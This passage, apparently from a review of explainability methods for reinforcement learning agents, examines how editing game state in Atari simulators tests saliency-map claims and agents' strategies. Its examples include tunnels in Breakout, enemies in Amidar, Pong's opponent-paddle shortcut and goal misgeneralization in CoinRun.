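The maze and brake-light examples both depend on breaking a correlation that holds in ordinary play. HackAtari's lazy opponent does the same for the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. An edit can also show which of two correlated things influences the other. Déletang and colleagues put a blue and a red agent in a corridor, where one, the leader, chose its direction at random and the other tried to copy it in the same step. Watching left the probability that blue was the leader at 0.5, however the two moved. When the researchers forced red to go left, that probability rose to 0.823 if blue went right and fell to 0.361 if blue went left.

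State control can also produce situations that are rare or that never occur in ordinary play. In the same study, another pair of agents learned to collect a reward in a square room, one with the reward placed anywhere and the other with it only in the southern part. In tests with the reward in the south, their success rates were 0.988 and 0.965. When the researchers moved the reward, the first agent did just as well everywhere. The second agent's success rate fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north, so what it had learned carried over to nearby positions but not across the room. Tosch and colleagues applied the idea to Breakout by launching the ball at 72 angles, 5° apart, including some that were absent from the agent's training.

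The researcher can also reload a saved state, hold everything else fixed, and repeat the same moment hundreds of times with different seeds to average out luck. A person watching ordinary play may never see exactly the same situation twice.

Answering some questions requires changing the simulator's state halfway through a run and recording what follows. Déletang and colleagues put two agents in a maze where a cue at the start showed which end would hold the reward. The agents could see only one tile around them, so the cue was soon out of sight. One agent had a memory layer and the other did not, yet both nearly always reached the correct end. As the agents neared the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed them across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still went to the correct end with a probability of 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability dropped to 0.107 after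 one cue and 0.004 after the other. After seeing the cue, it had been staying close to one wall and using that wall to determine which way to turn.

These simulators also give exact labels for the objects in the scene. With only images, the researcher has to use another program to locate the enemies, and that program's mistakes affect the result.

These experiments used small grid worlds with few objects, where it was easy to suspect that the floor mattered. The authors admit that choosing the right hypothesis takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they do not know how to automate it. They based their estimates on 1,000 runs and gave no confidence intervals. The missing intervals hardly matter for a drop as large as that of the agent without memory, from 0.990 to 0.107, but they would matter for a smaller one.

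### What watching can still rule out

Watching an agent takes little effort and works even in environments whose state cannot be changed. It can also weaken a causal claim. If an agent avoids nearby enemies, its behaviour in ordinary play should usually vary with their distance, so a lack of variation would be evidence against that explanation. Atrey and colleagues describe statistical dependence as almost always a precondition for causation, and they looked for it in recorded Amidar play before they edited the game state.

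The check only works if the factor varies enough. Oxygen might appear irrelevant to a Seaquest agent if it never ran low during the recorded games. A missing association can also result from opposing influences that cancel out. The standard example, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) credits to Hesslow, is that birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives equations for this kind of case, which here become

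pregnancy = α · pill + noise₁
thrombosis = β · pregnancy − αβ · pill + noise₂.

Substituting the first line into the second gives thrombosis = β · noise₁ + noise₂. The pill terms cancel, so the pill and thrombosis are not associated in the data, even though the pill affects thrombosis in two ways.

*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the influences come from a smooth distribution, but it also calls cancellation a long-standing obstacle in practice. One reason is that near-cancellation leaves a weak association, which is hard to distinguish from none with a limited number of observations. Some methods therefore assume that every real connection produces a correlation above a minimum size. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) discusses this assumption and how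 often it fails.

Trained agents may be especially prone to near-cancellation, because training rewards them for compensating when something gets in their way. One of Déletang and colleagues' agents had to reach a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed and could then be opened only with a key. The agent picked up the key with a probability of 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open. In ordinary play, it got the reward with a probability of 0.974 when it had picked up the key and 0.989 when it had not, so the key looked useless. When the researchers controlled whether the agent had the key, the probabilities were 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it. Ordinary play hid the key's effect because the agent almost never went without the key when the door was closed.

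The door shows the same pattern. The agent got the reward with a probability of 0.995 when the door was open and 0.960 when it was closed, a difference of only 0.035. To isolate the route through the key, the researchers combined the chance of picking up the key with the key's effect on the reward:

- **Door closed:** 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 = 0.978
- **Door open:** 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 = 0.744

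Along this route, closing the door raises the chance of a reward by 0.234, because it leads the agent to fetch the key. This nearly makes up for the closed door blocking the way. For a second agent, which always fetched the key, the same calculation gave about 0.001.

Researchers who cannot rerun an episode can still estimate what an agent would have done if they know something about similar agents. In another of the team's experiments, an unknown agent took a red reward rather than a green one after one of two gates opened. Using two reference agents, one trained to collect red rewards and the other green, the team estimated a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would also have taken red if the other gate had opened. This estimate assumes that the agent is like one of the two reference agents, and researchers cannot check it without a rerun.

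### Edits that change more than they should

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions into three classes by what they change. The classes depend on which semantic concepts the researcher is interested in.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Semantic concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Adding noise that a person would not notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
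| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the input image, for example by blurring a patch to make a perturbation map, and the network may not be able to respond sensibly to the result.

A semantics-preserving edit tests whether the agent treats equivalent situations alike. For example, mirroring a wall that has a tunnel preserves the tunnel, so an agent that aims at tunnels should aim at the mirrored one.

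A fat-hand edit is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. Atrey and colleagues take the term from causal modelling, citing Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*. For example, teleporting the player in Amidar to see how it behaves in another corridor also changes its distance from every enemy. If the player then turns around, the reason could be the corridor or the enemies.

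Readers cannot identify a fat-handed edit from the table alone. If a researcher moves an enemy closer to test whether closeness matters, all three columns also read "changed", but changing the concept is the purpose of the experiment. The edit is fat-handed only if it also changes a concept that should have stayed the same. In the driving game, if moving the car closer also changes its light, the edit is a sound test of the total effect of distance, but a fat-handed test of whether the agent judges distance by sight.

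A simulator with editable state makes it fairly easy to look for these side effects. The researcher can export the state before and after the edit and compare every variable. This will catch an edit that moves an enemy but also turns it around. It can miss changes in relations between objects, because a simulator may store the positions of the player and the enemies but not the distances between them. The researcher has to calculate the relevant distances and lines of sight separately. It also helps to run the edited and unedited copies for a few frames with the same actions, because some variables, such as the brake light, change only when the game next updates them.

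Some edits have unavoidable side effects. Moving a tunnel to the other side of the wall changes its distance from the ball, unless the ball moves too, which puts the ball in a different part of the screen. The researcher can try both edits, moving the tunnel alone and moving it with the ball, and compare the results. If the agent goes for the tunnel both times, neither side effect is likely to be the explanation. If it does so only once, the difference between the two edits suggests what to test next.

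## Saliency maps tested in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues ran three experiments in Toybox to test whether saliency maps support the explanations that researchers draw from them. In one, they moved the tunnel in Breakout. The other two were in Amidar. Their paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. In 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* referred readers to it for a detailed analysis of saliency maps for these agents.

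Atrey and colleagues began with their survey of papers that cited the original descriptions of Jacobian, perturbation, object and attention saliency. The 46 claims they found break down as follows:

| Saliency method | Claims | With an explanation of behaviour | With an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
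| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Of the 46 claims, 17 came from one paper, by Yang and colleagues (2018), so the figures describe a small literature, almost all of it about Atari games. Later authors have sometimes interpreted the figures more broadly. For example, Beylier and colleagues cite the survey as finding that researchers had verified only 7% of "interpretability claims" by experiment, but the survey counted only claims based on saliency maps, from 11 papers.

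Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of the three experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent kept to its route and left the pellet uneaten. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked well against a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) ran the third experiment, on a Seaquest agent that did not seem to have learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They let it play several more games, and it usually died of suffocation rather than in collisions. This supports their explanation, although they only watched the agent and did not change its oxygen.

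### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Many of the surveyed claims were also too vague to test. No saliency method defines "aiming", for example, so two people can look at the same map and describe different strategies. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

X is a set of semantic concepts that a person can identify in the image, such as the bricks. R is something the network has learned to compute from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames.

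In one of the surveyed claims, Mott and colleagues say that a Space Invaders agent places "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one. In the template, this becomes: {the areas beside the ship} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to {detect a bullet entering them}, resulting in {moving the other way}. A researcher could test this by placing a bullet in the left-hand area. The claim fails if the ship doesn't move right, or if a bullet well outside the area has the same effect.

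Yang and colleagues' claim that their Enduro agent "celebrates" in advance is much harder to test. When the agent was only 13 cars short of its target, the saliency moved from the cars to the mileage board. The board can serve as X, but the claim predicts no behaviour that could serve as B. An agent that celebrates may drive just like one that doesn't, so no experiment could refute the claim. A researcher could test a narrower version, for example that near the end the agent reacts less to other cars and so hits them more often.

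Atrey and colleagues test a claim in this form by changing the part of the game state that contains X and computing the saliency map again. They reason that the network's weights stay fixed after training, so a representation of tunnels should produce a similar pattern of saliency wherever the tunnel is. A different pattern counts against the claim. This procedure tests the link between X and R, but not whether the agent carries out B. Only the score experiment below also measured how well the agent played.

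All three case studies used agents trained with A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. Each agent trained for 40 million iterations with default settings, using the convolutional network that DQN's developers introduced in 2015. Atrey and colleagues watched the agents play, chose behaviours that looked interesting or that other researchers had made famous, and wrote a hypothesis for each.

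### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first hypothesis was: {bricks} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned to {identify a partially complete tunnel}, resulting in {manoeuvring the paddle to hit the ball toward that region}. Atrey and colleagues started from a frame in which the perturbation map was bright around a gap in the wall. They then made four kinds of change:

- mirroring the bricks from left to right
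- mirroring the bricks, the ball and the paddle together
- shifting the bricks sideways by different distances
- shifting the bricks left and also moving the ball and paddle to the far left.

These semantics-preserving edits all keep the tunnel, so if the agent looks for tunnels, the saliency map should show a similar bright patch in the tunnel's new place, but neither mirrored scene had one. Shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency depended heavily on location, and that a tunnel forming just before a bright patch appears does not show that the tunnel causes the patch.

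The Breakout study presents only heatmaps, without the averages or correlations given in the Amidar studies. This makes it hard to judge how large the changes were or how many other frames would show them.

There is also a simple reason for the map to change. The first layers of the agent's network are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters all over the screen. If the tunnel moves, the pattern of features that these layers produce moves with it, at least approximately. The network then flattens the features into one long list and passes them to a layer with a separate weight for every entry. Leaving out that layer's later processing, the output of one of its units is

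z = Σ w(i, j) · φ(i, j),

where φ(i, j) is the feature at location (i, j) and w(i, j) is its weight. If the whole pattern moves d columns to the right, and nothing falls off the edge, the output becomes

z′ = Σ w(i + d, j) · φ(i, j).

The two are equal for every pattern only if weights d columns apart are equal, and the design doesn't ensure this. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) makes the same point about flattening in general, explaining that shifting an image moves the features but not the weights, so the output usually changes.

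In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose networks average each feature over the whole screen instead of flattening the feature maps. The average is the same wherever the feature occurs, so the output depends much less on position. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer parameters. The gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player, so they suspect that reduced sensitivity to position was responsible. Breakout also has a fixed view, but playing it requires knowing whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle.

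Training can add to the asymmetry, because an agent that usually digs at one end of the wall sees few tunnels at the other end and gets little practice using them.

The mirrored scenes are a fair test even though the best action may change from left to right. Perturbation saliency is based on the distance between two sets of logits, which stays the same if the logits for "left" and "right" swap places in both sets. An agent that treated the two sides of the screen alike would therefore produce an exactly mirrored map.

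A saliency map can therefore change when the tunnel moves and still be accurate for every frame. Blurring the gap changed the network's output a lot in the original frame and less in the mirrored one, as could happen if the network responds to a gap in one part of the wall. The experiment does count against the claim that the agent has learned to identify tunnels, because an agent that had learned this would respond similarly to a tunnel on either side.

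Atrey and colleagues go further, writing that the tunnel's presence was not responsible for the saliency in the original frame. But the tunnel could matter on one side of the screen and not on the other. The maps also do not show where the agent would have sent the ball, which Tosch and colleagues examined in a separate Toybox experiment on tunnels. A simulator with editable state is convenient for making these changes but not essential, since Atrey and colleagues note that someone could make them directly in the image.

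### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the agent has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The yellow figure that the agent controls was almost always salient. More surprisingly, the score at the edge of the board was often just as salient. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might have learned that a rising score goes with higher reward or, because the game is deterministic, that it might have learned something like a lookup table from scores to directions. They combined these into a second hypothesis, that a salient score means the agent has learned to find its way around the board by the score and therefore takes similar successful routes from game to game.

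They tested it by changing the score in four ways:

- **Reset:** set the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** choose a number from 0 to 200 and keep it for the whole game.
- **Decreasing:** start at 3,000 and subtract between 1 and 20 at every step.

For each condition, Atrey and colleagues recorded the accumulated reward and the mean saliency in a box around the score over the first 1,000 steps, averaged across 50 samples. All four edits changed the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. They concluded that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that very similar maps can accompany quite different play.

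This conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence against the saliency map than it first appears. Suppose an agent does look up its next turn from the score. Painting over the score will then change the network's output whether the score is right or wrong, but a wrong score will send the agent down the wrong passage. An accurate saliency map of this agent would therefore stay steady while the agent played worse.

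The saliency map suggested that the score mattered, and when Atrey and colleagues changed the score, the agent did play differently. They draw the lesson that a correlation between a rising score and persistent saliency does not imply causation. That is true in general, but in this case the score had a causal effect.

The experiment does not show that the agent uses the score to infer the state of the board. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game, or one that jumps every few steps, is unlike anything in normal play, so the agent might do badly because the image is unfamiliar. A more specific test would stop the agent at a junction and display the score it normally has at a different junction. If the agent has memorized which turn to take at each score, it should then take the turn it normally takes at that other junction.

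Atrey and colleagues also checked whether the edits that changed the reward most were accompanied by the largest changes in saliency. At each step, they calculated how far the reward and the saliency had moved from their original values, then correlated the two differences. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were really no relationship, and researchers commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The appendix gives these values:

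| Change to the score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | r = 0.274, p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | r = −0.10, p = 0.0015 | r = 0.149, p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random | r = 0.142, p = 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | r = −0.02, p = 0.49 | r = 0.281, p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Fixed | r = 0.041, p = 0.20 | r = −0.02, p = 0.44 | r = 0.286, p = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decreasing | r = 0.119, p = 0.00015 | r = −0.09, p = 0.0067 | r = 0.261, p = 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

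The main text describes the object saliency results as insignificant for all but one intervention, but the table shows significant results for three of the four, with the fixed score as the exception. For Jacobian saliency, all four are significant.

The correlations are still weak. The largest, 0.286, means that one difference accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.286² ≈ 0.08). The p-values also overstate the evidence. They match what a standard test would give for 1,000 independent measurements, but the data are 1,000 consecutive steps of two averaged curves, and each step closely resembles the one before it.

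Dead agents further complicate the comparison. If an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. A death therefore moved both quantities away from their original values, which could create a correlation unrelated to what the map shows about a living agent. The data support calling the relationship "weak", but they can't establish that there is none.

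### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third hypothesis came from an impression that enemies near the player were brighter on the saliency map. It held that if an enemy is salient, the agent has learned to recognise when an enemy is near, and so keeps clear of collisions. To check the impression, Atrey and colleagues first recorded each enemy's saliency and its Manhattan distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical distance) over 1,000 frames of one game. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away at each step and measured the saliency again.

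They report no correlation between distance and saliency in the recorded play, and an effect close to zero when they moved the enemies. For object saliency, this is mostly right. When they moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. In recorded play, three of the five enemies also had correlations near zero, counting enemy 2, whose listed correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.0298. The listed p-value of 0.35 is impossible for −0.298 with 1,000 frames, but it fits −0.0298. Enemy 4, however, had a correlation of −0.275 with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸, so it was more salient when it was closer, as the hypothesis predicts.

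The main text also says that there was no correlation for perturbation saliency. The values in the appendix are rather different:

| Enemy | r, watching | Slope, watching | r, moving the enemy | Slope, moving the enemy | p, moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.052 | −0.126 | −0.374 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.191 | −0.043 | 0.132 | 0.536 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.065 | −0.008 | −0.039 | 0.92 |
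| 4 | −0.320 | −0.103 | 0.003 | −0.005 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.217 | −0.062 | 0.032 | −0.083 | 0.71 |

In recorded play, all five enemies were more salient when they were nearer, and every p-value was below 10⁻⁸. The researchers' impression was therefore correct for this method. When they moved the enemies themselves, the correlation disappeared for all but enemy 1.

A relationship that appears in recorded play but not under intervention suggests a common cause. For example, the player and the enemies might tend to meet in parts of the board that are salient for other reasons. Moving an enemy would then change its distance from the player without changing what makes the area salient.

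The slopes make this reading less certain. A slope measures how much saliency changes per unit of distance, whereas a correlation also depends on how widely the distances vary. If the researchers moved the enemies over a smaller range than the enemies cover in ordinary play, the correlations would shrink even if distance had the same effect on saliency. The slopes did not consistently shrink under intervention, and the slope for enemy 1 was about seven times as steep as in recorded play, assuming both use the same units.

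The intervention slopes are also very imprecise. For enemy 3, the slope of −0.039 and the p-value of 0.92 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.7, which includes both zero and −0.065, the slope from recorded play. The same is true of enemies 2, 4 and 5. The experiment found no good evidence that distance affects their saliency, but it was too noisy to rule out an effect as large as the one in recorded play.

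At least two entries in the table must be wrong, because a slope and its correlation always have the same sign, and those for enemies 4 and 5 do not. The Jacobian results have a similar problem. In recorded play, four of the five enemies had weak but significant negative correlations, from −0.076 to −0.145. Under intervention, the table gives a slope, correlation and p-value of 0 for every enemy. A correlation of zero cannot have a p-value of zero, so these entries probably come from a failed calculation or from data with no variation. They are therefore weak evidence for Atrey and colleagues' suggestion that distance has no effect.

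The experiment also leaves the last part of the hypothesis untested, because it measured saliency and not whether the agent avoided collisions. An agent could watch all enemies equally and still turn away only from the near ones. It could also react sharply, but only when an enemy comes within a certain distance, and a linear fit across all distances would describe that pattern poorly.

### One kind of agent per game

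Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use saliency maps "as an exploratory tool, not explanatory tool". A map can suggest a hypothesis, but confirming it takes an experiment or other evidence. The problems with the tables do not affect this advice much, because one counterexample in Breakout is enough to show that a bright tunnel on the map doesn't always mean the agent has a general concept of tunnels.

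The case studies cover one algorithm, one network design and two games, so they cannot show how often such explanations fail. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and say they are interested in methods of explanation, not in the explanations themselves. The 50 samples in the score experiment average out luck during play, but they do not measure how much separately trained agents differ.

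Work from the same laboratory suggests that such variation can be large. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, varying only the random seed within each set of ten. Each agent then played 100 games. The scores of one set of Breakout agents covered almost the whole range possible on the first level, so their average of 209.3 was a poor guide to the score of any particular game. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores of one set of ten agents formed two separate clusters. Saliency maps might vary more or less than scores do, but these results are a good reason to repeat a saliency experiment on several trained agents before drawing conclusions about agents in general.

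### Measuring attention by object

In response to these criticisms, Beylier and colleagues convert the maps into numbers, compare many agents under controlled conditions, follow them through training and test the resulting predictions against the agents' behaviour. They published the method in 2025 and revised it for a journal version in 2026.

Their basic measure is the attention profile, the share of saliency that falls on each object in the scene. "Attention" here means saliency, and the agents have no special attention layer. For Breakout, the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. The calculation uses a fixed set of 50 inputs in which every object is visible and none overlap:

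1. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer, according to how much each contributed.
2. The method keeps the most relevant units, enough to account for 90% of the total.
3. It traces each of these units back to the pixels of the input.
4. It adds up the relevance of the pixels that belong to each object and averages over the inputs.

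For an object o and N inputs, the result is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ rₖ(x) · rₖ(o, x),

where rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output for input x, and rₖ(o, x) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that unit. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

#### Brick colours in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of future rewards. Early in training, the profiles of all four changed in much the same way. Attention moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the profiles diverged, and the bricks received about 60% of attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Performance alone does not explain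 the difference, because QR-DQN scored around 400, about the same as A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

If the profiles reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN more than the other two. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward,

so that −1 means the agent lost all its reward and 0 means the change made no difference. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, they changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four.

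This is a much stronger use of saliency than the claims in the 2020 survey, because the profiles predicted which agents would fail and the control could have shown that any change of colour was enough to make them fail. But the comparison involves only four algorithms, and the two that failed have several things in common, including a replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse during training. Beylier and colleagues tested the buffer's effect by training three more agents at each of several buffer sizes, from 100 to 1,000,000 entries. Larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

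The test also concerns the bricks' appearance, not their arrangement. An A2C agent that keeps playing well when the bricks change colour might still respond to a gap in the wall, which remains visible. The result therefore doesn't show whether these agents aim at tunnels.

#### Two balls in Pong

For a more controlled experiment, Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of Pong. The first has one ball and the usual rewards. The second adds a second ball that carries no reward. In the third, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses a point each time it misses. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

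The agents attended mainly to the original ball in the second version and to the added one in the third. To compare the two groups, the researchers used a statistic R that is 0 when profiles are no more alike within groups than between them, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. They found R = 0.97. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the smallest their test could produce, because it compared the real grouping with only 99 random ones.

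They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same pattern of attention, so a colour preference does not explain the result.

Agents from the second version also still gave the worthless ball some attention, and they sometimes pursued it in the trials. The score alone would not have revealed this.

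#### How far the profiles can be trusted

A profile depends partly on the saliency method used to compute it. Layer-wise relevance propagation places more of its saliency on the objects than the other methods do. In the Pong experiments, the gradient method, the perturbation method and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. They also put more on the agent's score. Beylier and colleagues suggest that, because these maps are blurrier, saliency from the paddle may spill onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

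The main patterns nevertheless held. DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks under all four methods, and the Pong agents' preferences between the two balls stayed the same. Results were less consistent in a third experiment, in which simulated human arms had to press coloured buttons. Agents paid more attention to the buttons if the buttons had moved during training. The difference was significant with relevance propagation (p = 0.009). Gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

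An object's size also affects its share of attention. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong but not the paddles, the ball's share rose substantially, even in untrained networks. An untrained network has no strategy, so the increase there must come from the image and the way the method measures attention. It is therefore risky to conclude that the bricks matter more to an agent than the ball does because their share is larger. Comparing the bricks' share between two agents on the same images is safer, and most of the paper's results are comparisons of this kind.

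The method also needs a list of objects in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are difficult to label, so the method cannot directly test whether an Amidar agent attends to *nearby* enemies. Tunnels in Breakout pose a similar problem because they consist of missing bricks, and the Breakout profile has no entry for a gap.

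## Claims about an agent's strategy tested by changing the game

Watching where an agent sends the ball is a more direct way to find out whether it aims at tunnels. In a behavioural test, researchers change the game, let the agent keep playing and record what it does, without using a heatmap. This suits explanations based on a goal ("it wants the coin") or a cue ("it follows the ball"), because an agent with a different goal or cue would behave differently in some altered version of the game.

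### Four tests in Toybox

Tosch and colleagues ran four tests of this kind in 2019. In the first, they tested a Breakout agent, trained with PPO for 50 million steps, by launching the ball at 72 angles. The agent handled most of them, including angles it had probably never encountered in training, although its scores varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls without ever reaching the bricks or the paddle.

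Vertical launches sometimes exposed a weakness. The agent hit the ball with the exact centre of its paddle, and the ball went straight up and came straight down again, repeatedly, without the agent making any progress. Tosch and colleagues write that people do not play like this. A score from ordinary games would not have revealed the behaviour.

The second test examined whether the agent aims at tunnels. For each brick, the researchers removed all the other bricks in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They then measured how many steps the agent took to hit the remaining brick. The median ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should be about as quick on the left of the wall as on the right, but this one was not. It cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to the left of that and some bricks in the upper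 left a little more slowly. The other bricks took about equally long. When the researchers watched it play, the agent sent the ball to the same predictable places whatever the board looked like.

This fits the idea that the agent strikes where it usually strikes, and that a tunnel is a by-product. However, Tosch and colleagues tested a single agent, trained with a different algorithm from the one in Atrey and colleagues' tunnel study. Some bricks may also be easier for any player to reach. A useful test would compare how quickly the agent hits a brick in the bottom row when the rest of that brick's column is missing and when it is intact. An agent whose strategy is to finish tunnels should be faster when the rest of the column is missing.

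In the third test, Tosch and colleagues checked whether an Amidar agent had learned to avoid enemies. The agent had trained only against enemies that follow the lookup table. The researchers ran it against all four movement rules, first with the enemies in their usual starting places and then with all of them starting close to the player. When the enemies started in their usual places, the agent made progress under every rule, because they begin far away and need time to reach the player. It also did surprisingly well when they started nearby.

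The reason was the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies. The agent was using up its jumps at the beginning of the game. When the researchers disabled the button, the agent performed about as well as before with the enemies in their usual places. But with the enemies nearby, it died quickly under every rule except the lookup table, which sends displaced enemies straight back to their usual loops. Tosch and colleagues suggest that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths and not necessarily learned to avoid enemies.

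That may be right, but an enemy that starts next to the player and gives chase could catch even a player who tries to avoid it, and the test has no such player for comparison. It is also unclear whether the early jumps were a response to the nearby enemies or a habit. Comparing the timing of the agent's jumps with and without enemies nearby would help settle this.

The player in Space Invaders can shelter under three shields. In the last test, Tosch and colleagues removed two at a time to see whether the agent would spend more time under the one that was left. They also ran games with all three shields and with none. The agent favoured the same parts of the screen in every condition.

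This result suggests that the agent does not use the shields for shelter, but it may have had little need for shelter, because Tosch and colleagues also found that choosing actions at random worked fairly well in their version of the game. Some other agents do depend on the shields in some way. Blüml and colleagues reported in the 2025 HackAtari paper that moving the shields three pixels to the right in the original game cut a DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475. A PPO agent's score fell only from 1,406 to 1,158, which is within the margin of error.

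### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A Pong agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, instead of the ball itself. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut with the help of agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents work in stages:

image → objects and their properties → relations between objects → action.

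The properties include position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations such as distance and speed, and a small network uses these to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree so that they can trace each action back through conditions such as "the ball is above the paddle". They found the shortcut in Pong by inspecting agents of this kind.

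They then examined ordinary agents trained with PPO on stacks of four black-and-white frames. The agents scored well, and importance maps marked the ball and both paddles, where a sensible player would look. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agent could not catch the ball. They ran a second test with HackAtari's lazy opponent, which stops moving after it returns the ball.

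The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important. But it could not show whether the agent was using the paddle to locate its opponent or the ball, because the paddle would be bright on the map in either case.

With the readable agents, the researchers could also remove the cue. They left out the distance between the two paddles, so the agent had to rely on other information such as the ball's position. This corrected the problem.

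A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues reported that PPO agents averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Blüml and colleagues later tested a wider range of agents:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
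| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with the background masked out | 18 | 12 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The first four are related algorithms that learn the value of each action. They all lost much of their score against the lazy opponent, as did PPO. IMPALA, which has a larger network, lost almost nothing, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. PPO, however, kept most of its score when its input images showed only the objects, even though the opponent's paddle was still visible. The paper does not explain why hiding the background would make an agent rely less on the opponent.

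### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, "it seeks the coin" and "it runs to the end" describe the same behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

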